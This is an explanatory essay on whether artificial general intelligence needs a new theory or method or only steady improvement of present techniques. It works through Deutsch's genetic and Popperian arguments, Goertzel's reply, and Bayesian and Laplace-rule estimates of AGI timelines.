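# Does general artificial intelligence need a missing insight, or only steady improvement of present methods?

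## The dispute and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers have wanted to build one since the 1950s, and for nearly as long they have disagreed about what is preventing it. Some think nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it, and that no amount of computing power will make up for the missing idea. Others think existing methods will be enough if they are steadily improved and run on more and faster computers.

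The disagreement has continued through a year of major advances in AI. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its Astra model in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several recent results, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI systems helped to produce in November. Yet some of the people who built the present methods have turned to other approaches. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on learning by trial and error,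 have each founded a company to try something else, and each company has raised more than a billion dollars, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI publication Transformer (which shares its name with the network design discussed below).

### Three positions

The strong missing-insight claim is that nobody can build AGI without a new theory of what intelligence is. The physicist David Deutsch made a well-known case for it in a 2012 essay. Unqualified statements of it are harder to find among people who build AI. Francesca Rossi of IBM comes close in the company's *Beyond big models*, where she asks the field to focus on "how intelligence works". But her remedy is to combine different approaches, which sounds more like a request for new methods than for a theory.

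If people built a machine with the full range of human abilities without being able to explain intelligence, that would refute the strong claim. The claim also becomes somewhat less plausible whenever engineers produce, without a theory, an ability that its defenders had said would need one. But defenders can always reply that the machine merely imitates the ability, so the claim is testable only if they name the test beforehand and stick to it.

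The moderate missing-insight claim is that AGI needs one or a few new methods, but no new theory of intelligence. These methods would be as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Some senior people lean this way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research" after five years of making models bigger. Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%, according to the publication Transformer. He also expects AGI within three years, so the moderate claim need not imply a long wait.

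It is less clear that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks AGI needs a missing insight. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* as betting that researchers will find another architecture that is as big a gain as the transformer was over its predecessor. Marcus takes this as a concession, but the quoted words are weaker than his headline. Altman could expect a much better architecture without thinking that AGI depends on it.

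The moderate claim could fail in two opposite ways. AGI might arrive without another method as significant as the transformer. Or several such methods might arrive while the same failures persisted, which would push people towards the strong claim.

The incremental view is that present methods, improved step by step and given more resources, will reach AGI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the simplest argument for it in a remark that John D. Cook's blog quotes in *AGI, ASI, A*I*. If you eyeball the rate at which capabilities are increasing, he says, it looks as if AGI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. The argument depends on the assumption that this trend will continue.

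Hardly any incrementalist needs to believe that size alone is enough, though the incremental view is often confused with that idea. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the authors then checked, describes a camp of "scaling maximalists", but even they expect small improvements in method along the way. An incrementalist can therefore agree with LeCun that merely scaling language models will not produce human-level AI.

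A long stall in some named ability, while spending rose and small improvements accumulated, would count against the incremental view. Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do better on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps. Better benchmark scores would not settle the dispute, since both sides expect them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further, arguing that existing benchmarks test only some of the requirements of general intelligence, so rising scores do not show that a model meets the rest. This is fair, but a critic who lists a requirement that no benchmark covers should also propose a test for it.

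In practice the incremental view and the moderate claim overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that new paradigms have in the past arrived when an old one stopped improving with scale, and that they let scaling continue. If progress stalled again, it argues, the labs would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and then resume. On this account one can forecast AI by extending the trend even if the moderate claim is true. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a workable proposal already exists. If none does, the pause lasts until somebody invents one.

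### What people mean by an insight

Much of the dispute comes from the different meanings of "insight". It can mean a theory of intelligence that explains what thinking is and from which a design would follow. It can mean a method, such as the transformer, that works very well although nobody fully understands why. Or it can mean a useful trick, such as a better way of filtering training data, that improves performance by a few per cent. Tricks matter a good deal in aggregate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, attribute most of the gains in training efficiency to the combined effect of many small changes. If tricks count as insights, everybody agrees that AGI needs more insights, and there is no dispute.

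People can agree on the recent history of AI and still disagree about whether it included a missing insight. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some researchers felt that something more was needed, and John D. Cook points out on his blog that reasoning models and the use of tools came afterwards. Somebody waiting for a theory will say that these weren't the missing insights, because neither explains what intelligence is. Somebody waiting for a method may say that they were, and feel vindicated. An incrementalist will say that researchers had been working on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) since the 1980s, and that applying it to language models was the kind of steady improvement incrementalists expect.

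### From Turing to reasoning models

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game that tested whether a machine, answering in writing, could pass for a person. The test depended only on behaviour, so nobody needed a theory of thought to run it. The organisers of the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name, planned instead to start with a description of intelligence. They conjectured that people could describe its every feature precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

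Symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the following decades, kept to that order. Researchers wrote down knowledge and rules of reasoning by hand. In the 1970s, for instance, they asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Transformer notes that the program left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed a rival to symbolic AI in the late 1950s. His perceptron was a simple neural network, a set of connected units that adjusts the strength of its connections with experience. By 1971 the symbolic researchers had pushed it aside.

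Funding for AI fell sharply twice. In the mid-1970s, the British and American governments cut their support after results fell well short of promises. Expert systems, commercial programs built from specialists' rules much like the medical one, boomed in the 1980s. Their market collapsed at the end of the decade, and a second funding shortage lasted into the 1990s. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, told Musser that people in those years considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase".

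Neural networks recovered slowly. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each connection in a many-layered network contributed to an error, but the networks stayed small for a long time. In 2012 a network named AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the pictures, against about 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet combined an existing basic design with two fairly new resources, a set of about a million labelled pictures and the graphics processors used to train it. People have argued ever since about which deserves the credit.

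Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It lets every word in a passage draw directly on the others, and it trains efficiently on hardware that does many calculations at once. OpenAI enlarged the design from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that set connection strengths) in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3, and released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2024 it released o1, an early reasoning model that had learned by trial and error to work through a problem in writing before answering.

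### How a present model is made and run

Training begins with predicting text. A program cuts a very large collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the correct token got probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Gradient descent, which uses backpropagation, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process is repeated over trillions of tokens. Nobody teaches the network grammar or geography, but it learns a good deal of both because they help it predict text. Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how the prediction error falls as the model, the data and the computation grow.

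The resulting network can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check, such as formal proofs or code with tests. The model attempts each problem, usually many times, and the program passes or fails each attempt. Training then makes the choices that led to passes more likely and those that led to failures less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods that were not in any example. Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what a model knows still comes from human text and that models struggle where no answer is clearly right.

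A finished model also uses computation when it answers. A typical network does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so developers can increase the computation by having it write more. A reasoning model may write many pages of working, find a mistake and start again before it gives a short reply. Developers can also run the same question many times and keep the best result.

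The harness is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. It can save notes, run the model's code, feed back error messages and divide a job among several copies of the model. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) argues that enlarging a single model brings diminishing returns and that systems of this sort are the way past that limit. An incrementalist would count a harness as ordinary engineering, while a supporter of the moderate claim could call a good enough one a new method, and it is hard to say who would be wrong.

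Throughout this work, the network's parameters stay as they were at the end of training. Notes may accumulate in the harness, but they don't change the network. This is why continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after a system has gone into use, is a popular candidate for the missing method.

Critics object to different parts of present methods. LeCun objects to predicting raw words and pixels, and wants networks that predict an abstract summary of what they observe. Silver objects to starting from human data at all, and wants a system that learns everything from its own experience. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, thinks that a network with fixed parameters can only recombine what it has stored, and wants to join language models to explicit symbolic reasoning. Because they disagree, the fact that leading researchers think a new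 method is needed supports any particular method less than it seems to. The moderate claim could still be true, since more than one thing may be missing.

### What counts as AGI

The meaning of "AGI" has also changed, and the answer to the question depends on which meaning is used. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, considers what a system needs in order to learn, and thinks a truly intelligent machine would not have to train on the whole internet first.

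Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions of general artificial intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work. Another definition scores a system against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Genewein and colleagues require median human performance on most cognitive tasks, while Hassabis requires the full range of human abilities.

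If Agüera y Arcas is right about what the word means, the incremental view was proved right several years ago. Under OpenAI's definition, a system might qualify even if it could learn nothing lasting on the job, provided employers could work around the defect. Under Hassabis's, the dispute continues as long as machines lack even one human ability, whatever else they can do. The wording can also shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time it takes to put machines to work explains some of that 69-year gap, but probably not all of it.

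## The argument that one idea is missing

David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, published his 2012 essay in the online magazine Aeon. He argued that AI researchers were nowhere near AGI because they misunderstood what they were trying to build. The Oxford Martin School (2012) hosts a shorter version. Put into steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object, given enough time and memory. The brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer think as people do.
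2. In six decades of trying, researchers made no progress towards that program.
3. What sets people apart from everything else we know of is that they create new explanations. An AGI would have to do the same.
4. Extracting patterns from data cannot create an explanation, and neither can rewarding some behaviours and punishing others.
5. Conjecture and criticism can. The philosopher Karl Popper held that people learn by guessing and then weeding out their errors. Researchers who do not understand this process do not know what to program.
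6. Humans create explanations and apes do not, so the information that makes the difference must lie in the small part of human DNA that differs from a chimpanzee's. The missing idea may therefore be a single one.

Deutsch concludes that the whole problem belongs to philosophy and not to computer science, so he defends the strong missing-insight claim. But the genetic step in his argument is also compatible with the moderate claim, since a single idea could turn out to be a method. He also doesn't think philosophy would be enough, writing that clearing away the misconceptions "will not, by itself, provide the answer".

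### What universality proves

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation, given the right program. In the 1980s Deutsch extended the idea to physics with the principle that one suitable computer can simulate any physical process as closely as anyone likes. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, he says he proved that this principle holds if quantum theory is true. If so, some program would reproduce what a brain does, whether brains are digital or analogue, though it might run very slowly.

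*Why no AGI?* (2015), on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, gives a shorter argument that AGI is possible. Brains think, so it seems natural that a machine could. This is a good argument, but it leaves open whether the machine would need something like nerve cells. Universality implies that it would not. Deutsch also uses universality to answer the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraphs, and suspected that the computer was only the latest metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics.

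None of this helps anyone find the program. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible programs 1,000 bits long, which is roughly the length of a short sentence. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36. So a short program can exist even though nobody has a practical way to find it. Universality is compatible with the program being either very hard or quite easy to find.

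Universality even counts slightly against the strong claim. If a computer can simulate any physical object, engineers could in principle scan a brain and simulate it cell by cell, without understanding how it thinks. Evolution also produced brains without any understanding of how they work. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like AIs. He objects mainly that this would be the most immoral experiment in history, because of the suffering it would cause, and he doesn't rule out that it would work. A theory of intelligence might still be the only practical way to AGI, but that needs a separate argument, which the remaining steps have to provide.

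### Goertzel's explanation of the same failure

Deutsch wrote that in 2012 nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. This claim assumes that only the ability to create explanations counts as progress. By that measure, a chess program that beats the world champion is no closer to AGI than one that loses to a child. Someone who thinks general intelligence consists of many abilities working together would count gaining some of them as progress.

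Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, replied to Deutsch within days in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI is possible and that it differs from the narrow AI most researchers were working on, but he attributed its absence to three practical problems rather than a missing philosophy. Computers were too weak, hardly anybody funded work on AGI, and it was hard to combine many complicated components into one system when the behaviour of the whole was sensitive to each of them.

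Goertzel's first two reasons have held up well. Funding and computing power have both grown enormously since 2012, and machines have become much more capable. The evidence for his third reason is more mixed. He expected people to build an AGI by combining components for memory, reasoning, perception and so on, but the large advance came from training one kind of network on a great deal of text. Still, a harness does combine separate components around a model, and getting them to work together reliably is a real engineering problem. Deutsch could also reply that more money and faster machines have produced better AI but no AGI. Whether that is true depends on Deutsch's claims about learning.

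### Whether data can produce an explanation

Popper argued that observations never determine a theory. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of facts, so a person has to guess one and then look for mistakes in it. Deutsch gives an example in the Aeon version of his essay. He had seen thousands of dates, all in years beginning with 19, but he was not surprised when years started to begin with 20, because he understood how calendars work. Someone who only extended the past pattern would have expected another 19.

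The example defeats a learner that has seen only those dates, but one that had also seen prices, page numbers and the change from 1899 to 1900 could easily get the right answer, because the pattern that matters is in how people count. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written. The complaint that they only extend past patterns is much weaker when those patterns include arithmetic and arguments about why it works.

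Deutsch's objection to Bayesian learning is more precise. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis *H* a probability and revises it when data *D* arrive:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

If *H* is not on the learner's list, P(H) is zero, and it stays at zero whatever the data are. Deutsch is right that updating can fine-tune guesses or choose among them but cannot generate new ones. The standard reply is to put every hypothesis on the list from the start. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff showed how to do this by treating each computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs a higher starting probability. The list then includes everything a computer can express. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and crude approximations run into the enormous numbers above. The reply therefore replaces an objection of principle with the practical question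 of how a learner can reach the good hypotheses before it runs out of time. Deutsch would say that this is creativity and that nobody knows how it works, while an incrementalist would call it search, which has been getting better.

Thomas (2025) gives the most technical recent version of Deutsch's case in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, arguing that a lack of theory, rather than of data or scale, limits progress towards AGI. Thomas defines AGI differently, as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanations without limit. In the paper's first argument, Thomas compares a language model to a pocket calculator, which contains knowledge but can compute only a fixed set of functions. Once engineers have chosen the model's architecture, its vocabulary of tokens and the length of text it can take in, they have also fixed a family of possible models, one for each setting of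 the parameters. Training selects a member of this family, but neither training nor giving the model longer to think enlarges the family. If every member makes a certain error, no amount of training will remove it.

This is true, but it isn't clear how much it matters. The family is vast, and nobody has shown that it excludes the explanations an AGI would need. A human brain also has a fixed general design, and one could describe everything a person learns as a choice among its possible states. A model that can write and run programs and store the results also has access to a universal computer, so it can represent any hypothesis that can be written as a program. Thomas accepts that external memory enlarges the family, but objects that engineers added it from outside. That description seems fair, but it is an odd objection, since people did not design their own brains either and nobody thinks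 they lack general intelligence as a result.

The paper's second argument concerns cause and effect. Suppose that two switches, X and Y, are each on half the time and match 90% of the time. Someone who only watches them will see the same statistics whether X controls Y or Y controls X. But if someone turns X on by hand, Y will be on 90% of the time if X controls Y, and only 50% of the time if Y controls X. No formula that uses only the watched statistics can give the right answer in both cases, so neither more data of the same kind nor a bigger network will help.

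This theorem rules out one naive hope for scaling, but it applies equally to people who only observe. People get around it by intervening, and so do some present systems. A coding model intervenes when it changes a line of code, runs the program and checks the result, and reinforcement learning trains models on the consequences of their own choices. Text also contains reports of many experiments done by people. Thomas accepts that training with explicit interventions might lead to different results. If so, the argument supports a change in how developers train models, which is closer to the moderate claim than to the strong one.

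### Reward, and the example of evolution

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch uses chess programs to argue against learning by reward as a route to AGI. He writes that every improvement since Turing's first design came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. An AGI could learn chess, but it could also decide to play for the most interesting position, invent another game or refuse to play. Because there is no fixed test for what an AGI should output, he expects that the usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped".

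He generalises from chess to all AI, saying that all the effort that made AIs more capable went into narrowing their range of thoughts. Language models are a clear counterexample. Developers trained them on a single testable objective, predicting the next token, and the range of things they could do became much wider.

The essay's account of how human creativity evolved also makes it hard for Deutsch to insist that a fixed criterion never leads to creativity. He argues that creativity evolved because people needed it to copy their elders, not because it helped them to innovate, since hardly anybody innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. To imitate someone making a fire, for example, a child has to guess what each action is for. If that is right, selection for a narrow goal, the faithful copying of existing behaviour, produced a fully general ability to create explanations. Training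 a network to predict what people write is also a kind of selection for copying, though the parallel is loose and evolution had a great deal of time.

### Whether present models already conjecture and criticise

Many AI systems now propose answers, test them and throw away the bad ones. In FunSearch, for example, which DeepMind researchers described in 2023, a language model writes short programs, a second program runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as a starting point for more attempts. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before that had 496. Reasoning models do something similar within a single answer.

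This looks a lot like conjecture and criticism. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, from early 2024, Deutsch said that existing systems could not use a failed guess to make a better one, but that no longer describes them well. A better objection is that people usually supply the criticism. In FunSearch, a person wrote the scoring program, and the system could not determine that the program was scoring the wrong thing. Deutsch thinks a general intelligence's methods, criteria and objectives must all be its own. Present models can criticise a proof or a plan without a scoring program, though less reliably, and how far the standards they apply are their own is a matter of degree.

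He also distinguishes an explanation from a result. A grid with 512 points is a result, with or without an explanation of why it works. De Toffoli and Duede similarly argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding. That might be a good standard for mathematics, but it is a peculiar test of whether a machine can think, because it depends on what readers can follow.

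Deutsch gives no way to tell real conjecture from a good imitation. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a cat that climbs on a counter and jumps at a door handle, which it has never seen another cat do. This looks like a conjecture followed by a test, but Deutsch says it isn't. He says the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program that works in circumstances it has never met before, without any creativity. He may be right about the cat, but one can say the same about any new behaviour in any animal or machine, and then no behaviour could count as evidence of conjecture.

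Deutsch's defence is that nobody can define creativity. Once you define it, he told Naval, you can build a formal system that fits the definition, and that system could never produce anything from outside. His example is that a system that knew only the basic axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem, which shows that such axioms leave some truths unproved. The example is wrong as stated. Those axioms are enough to prove the theorem, in the form "if arithmetic is consistent, then it cannot prove this statement", and the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of it in the 1980s. Deutsch might mean instead that no such system would have *thought* of the theorem, but that is a claim about how well the system searches, and an argument about definitions can't settle it. His defence would also rule out a creative AGI, because universality implies that an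 AGI is a program, and any program is a formal system.

Deutsch did once name a test, saying in the same conversation that if chatbots "prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong". He added that he did not expect them to prove it or anything like it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, working with Anthropic's Claude. A person was involved, and Deutsch was speaking off the cuff, but he chose the example himself, nearly three years earlier, to show what such systems would never do.

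### Choosing one's own problems

Deutsch's main requirement for an AGI in recent years has been that it must choose its own problems. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation, he calls AI and AGI almost opposites, because an AI must do as it is told and creative people are disobedient. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he repeated the point in reply to a test Sam Altman had suggested, saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

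Others now make a similar argument about mathematics. After the Riemann proof, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) accuses such people of moving the goalposts. That charge doesn't quite fit Deutsch, who was already demanding disobedience in 2019. The colleague's complaint also has some substance. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who has reason to praise his company's model, has said it "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* in The Algorithmic Bridge.

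But it is hard to know what to conclude from the absence of self-chosen problems. Developers train models to do what users ask, and would consider a model defective if it worked on a problem of its own choosing instead. Brett Hall, who conducted the interviews with Ravikant, made this point to Deutsch, saying that if a future ChatGPT refused to chat, it might well be an AGI, and its makers would throw it away. So we shouldn't expect to see many disobedient models, whether or not anyone could build one. A fairer test would be to give a model time and tools but no task, and ask experts whether the problems it chose were worth working on. Ordinary people should be given the same test, since most of them have general intelligence but have never posed anything like the Riemann hypothesis.

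### How small the missing idea might be

The genetic step is the most original part of Deutsch's argument, and it can be quantified. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits, and the whole genome would fill about 775 megabytes.

In 2005 the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium counted about 35 million places where a single letter differs between humans and chimpanzees, or roughly one in every 90. Recording each one takes about 8 bits for the distance to the next difference and 2 bits for the new letter, which comes to 350 million bits, or about 44 megabytes. Other stretches of DNA don't line up one to one, because pieces have been added, lost or duplicated. In the complete ape genomes that Yoo and colleagues published in 2025, these stretches make up about an eighth of the genome. Writing them all out would take about another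 97 megabytes, bringing the total to about 140 megabytes.

This upper bound is generous, because about half of the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, many of the unmatched stretches are repetitive, and most of the differences probably don't affect the brain. If only one in a hundred matters, the bound falls to 1.4 megabytes, about the length of two long novels. Deutsch is right that the inherited difference is small.

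The DNA comparison doesn't show that the missing idea is small, because it leaves out everything that humans and chimpanzees share. Suppose general intelligence requires good perception, memory, control of a body and one further thing. A chimpanzee has the first three, so its DNA differs from ours only by the last, but a computer starts with none of them. Deutsch himself told Patel that the program that lets a wolf chase a rabbit through a forest was far beyond the robotics of the day. He would probably say that an AGI can do without that program, since telling a story round a campfire takes much less programming. He may be right, but he needs evidence beyond the DNA comparison that the ability to explain things works independently of the rest of an ape's mind.

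It also leaves out culture. A child inherits the ability to learn a language but has to learn the language itself from other people. By Deutsch's own account, people with creative minds lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress. A modern adult's abilities depend on an enormous amount of knowledge that is not in anyone's DNA. So the 140 megabytes are a limit on the extra learning machinery, and should be compared with the code that trains a language model, not with the model's parameters. That code is already small. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, but they were produced by training. Incrementalists recommend more or less this combination of a compact learning program and a vast amount to learn from.

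The small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA might not contain an idea. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and a few genetic changes that let brain cells keep dividing for longer could account for much of that. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that our brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. If humans are mostly scaled-up apes, the genetic argument supports scaling instead. Elephants have larger brains than we do, so size can't be everything, but their brains aren't built the way primate brains are.

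Deutsch has two answers. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind, despite having far less memory, if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. In the 2019 essay he also reverses the order of events, proposing that our ancestors first acquired the ability to imitate with understanding, and that its usefulness then drove the growth of memory. The first answer would show only that a small brain can hold a finished mind. Developing that mind might still take a large brain, much as engineers often train a large network and then transfer most of its ability to a smaller one. The second answer is a real alternative, because if it is correct, an innovation came before much scaling. But it is a conjecture about events that left few traces, and we cannot learn which came first by comparing living humans with living chimpanzees.

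## What decades without success show

Deutsch's other evidence for a missing idea is historical. In the version of his essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he refers to AI's "long record of failure", which by 2012 had lasted 56 years, counting from the Dartmouth meeting. That is not unusually long for a hard problem. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a forecasting report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, lists 11 ambitious scientific and technical goals that people eventually reached, after a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often such efforts fail, but it does show that a project can go 56 years without success and later succeed.

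### What else would have caused the failure

Failure points to a missing theory only if the other explanations made failure less likely. Bayes' rule, which the last section used for single hypotheses, has a convenient form for comparing two. Let *M* be the hypothesis that researchers lacked a necessary theory, *C* the hypothesis that they lacked computing power, and *F* the failure to build an AGI by 2012:

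P(M | F) / P(C | F) = [P(F | M) / P(F | C)] × [P(M) / P(C)]

Decades of failure are only slight evidence that a necessary theory was missing, because failure was also likely if computers were too weak. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. Say the probability of failure was 0.99 if a theory was missing and 0.90 if computers were too weak, since a clever programmer might have found a way around weak hardware. Multiplying the initial odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.1, raises the probability of a missing theory from 50% to 52%.

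That probability would reach 90% only if a shortage of computing power made failure just 11% likely, which is hard to believe of any serious shortage. This calculation is simplified, since the insight and the computing power may both have been missing, or neither. But adding more explanations that also predicted failure, such as Goertzel's point about combining components, doesn't make the failure stronger evidence for any one of them.

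Deutsch would reject the calculation because he doesn't think people should judge theories by their probabilities, but his own standard leads to much the same result. He follows Popper, who held that a failed prediction counts against the theory that made it. The view that computers were too weak did not predict an AGI by 2012, so the lack of one could not refute it.

### Laplace's rule

One can also estimate how much longer the failure is likely to last. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such problems, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If each year of research is treated as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is assumed equally likely at the start, then after *n* failed years in a row the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n+2).

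For several more trials, multiply the chances of failing each one, remembering that every new failure lowers the estimate a little:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

When the chances of failure in each trial are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so after *n* failures the chance of at least one success in *m* more trials is 1 − (n+1)/(n+m+1). With 56 failures by the end of 2012, the rule gives a 1.7% chance of AGI in 2013, 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2069. So even someone who knew only AI's record of failure would have had no grounds for ruling out success within a couple of decades.

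The rule has two defects, but only the second matters here. The first, which Sevilla and Erdil point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), is that the answer depends on the length of a trial. After a decade without an earthquake, the chance of another quiet decade is 67% if a trial is a decade, but 52% if it is a year. They recommend a formula in which the chance of no success in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). For AI in 2012, this formula makes almost no difference because the record was already long, and it also gives a 20% chance of success by 2026.

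The more serious defect is that Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Applied in 1956, it would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. Some of the field's founders were about that optimistic, but people who know how long ambitious research usually takes would not have been. The rule's estimate is still too high in 2012, because it started too high and only the failures have lowered it.

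### Davidson's version

Davidson corrects this by choosing the starting chance separately. If that chance is 1/N and the rest of Laplace's rule is unchanged, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(N+n). Laplace's rule itself uses an N of 2. Davidson prefers an N of about 300 when each trial is a year, based on how often research fields reach their main goals, how rarely technology transforms society, and how long mathematical conjectures stay open. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

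With N at 300, the long record of failure lowers the yearly chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 356. The chance of success in the 14 years after 2012 is 3.8%, against 4.5% for the first 14 years of research. The forecast is low mainly because Davidson expected from the start that AGI would be hard, and the failures lower it only slightly.

In a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the model, a reader objects that a "first trial" at AGI isn't a clear-cut event and can't have a sensible probability. The objection is fair for the year 1956 alone, but a starting chance of 1 in 300 also implies a 25% chance of success within a century of serious work, and people can have a reasonable opinion about that.

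The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. A year of one researcher's work might seem a natural unit, but when the number of researchers grows exponentially, it makes the forecast bunch up around a particular time, which Davidson finds implausible. He prefers to count each 1% increase in the total years that researchers have worked on AI. In a further version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. These were his estimates in 2021 of the chance of AGI by 2036, where AGI must also cost no more than a human doing the same work:

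| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central estimate almost quadruples from the first row to the last, mainly because Davidson expected research and computing to grow quickly, so that a few years would contain many trials. In the last row, half the weight also goes to models in which the count of trials starts late, when machines had become powerful enough for failure to be informative.

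Choosing what counts as a trial therefore means taking a side in the dispute. Anyone who thinks computing power was the obstacle should give little weight to failures before about 2000, when, by Davidson's estimate, computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. On Deutsch's view, only serious attempts at a theory of how minds create explanations should count, and there have been so few of those that the record is weak evidence of how hard such a theory would be to find.

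Davidson also considers someone who starts with a 20% suspicion that AGI is impossible. The arithmetic is the same if "impossible" becomes "impossible without a theory that nobody has", so it applies directly to the strong missing-insight claim. The effect of 64 years of failure depends on the chance of success this person gave the first year, assuming success was possible. If that chance was 1 in 300, the suspicion rises to 23%. If it was 1 in 20, the suspicion rises to 52%. The failure should therefore have made people who expected AGI quickly much more suspicious, while people who always thought it would take a century or more have learned very little from it.

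### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

AI researchers did succeed at many things before 2012, and they often described these successes as steps towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to this in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Two researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus wrote that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon.

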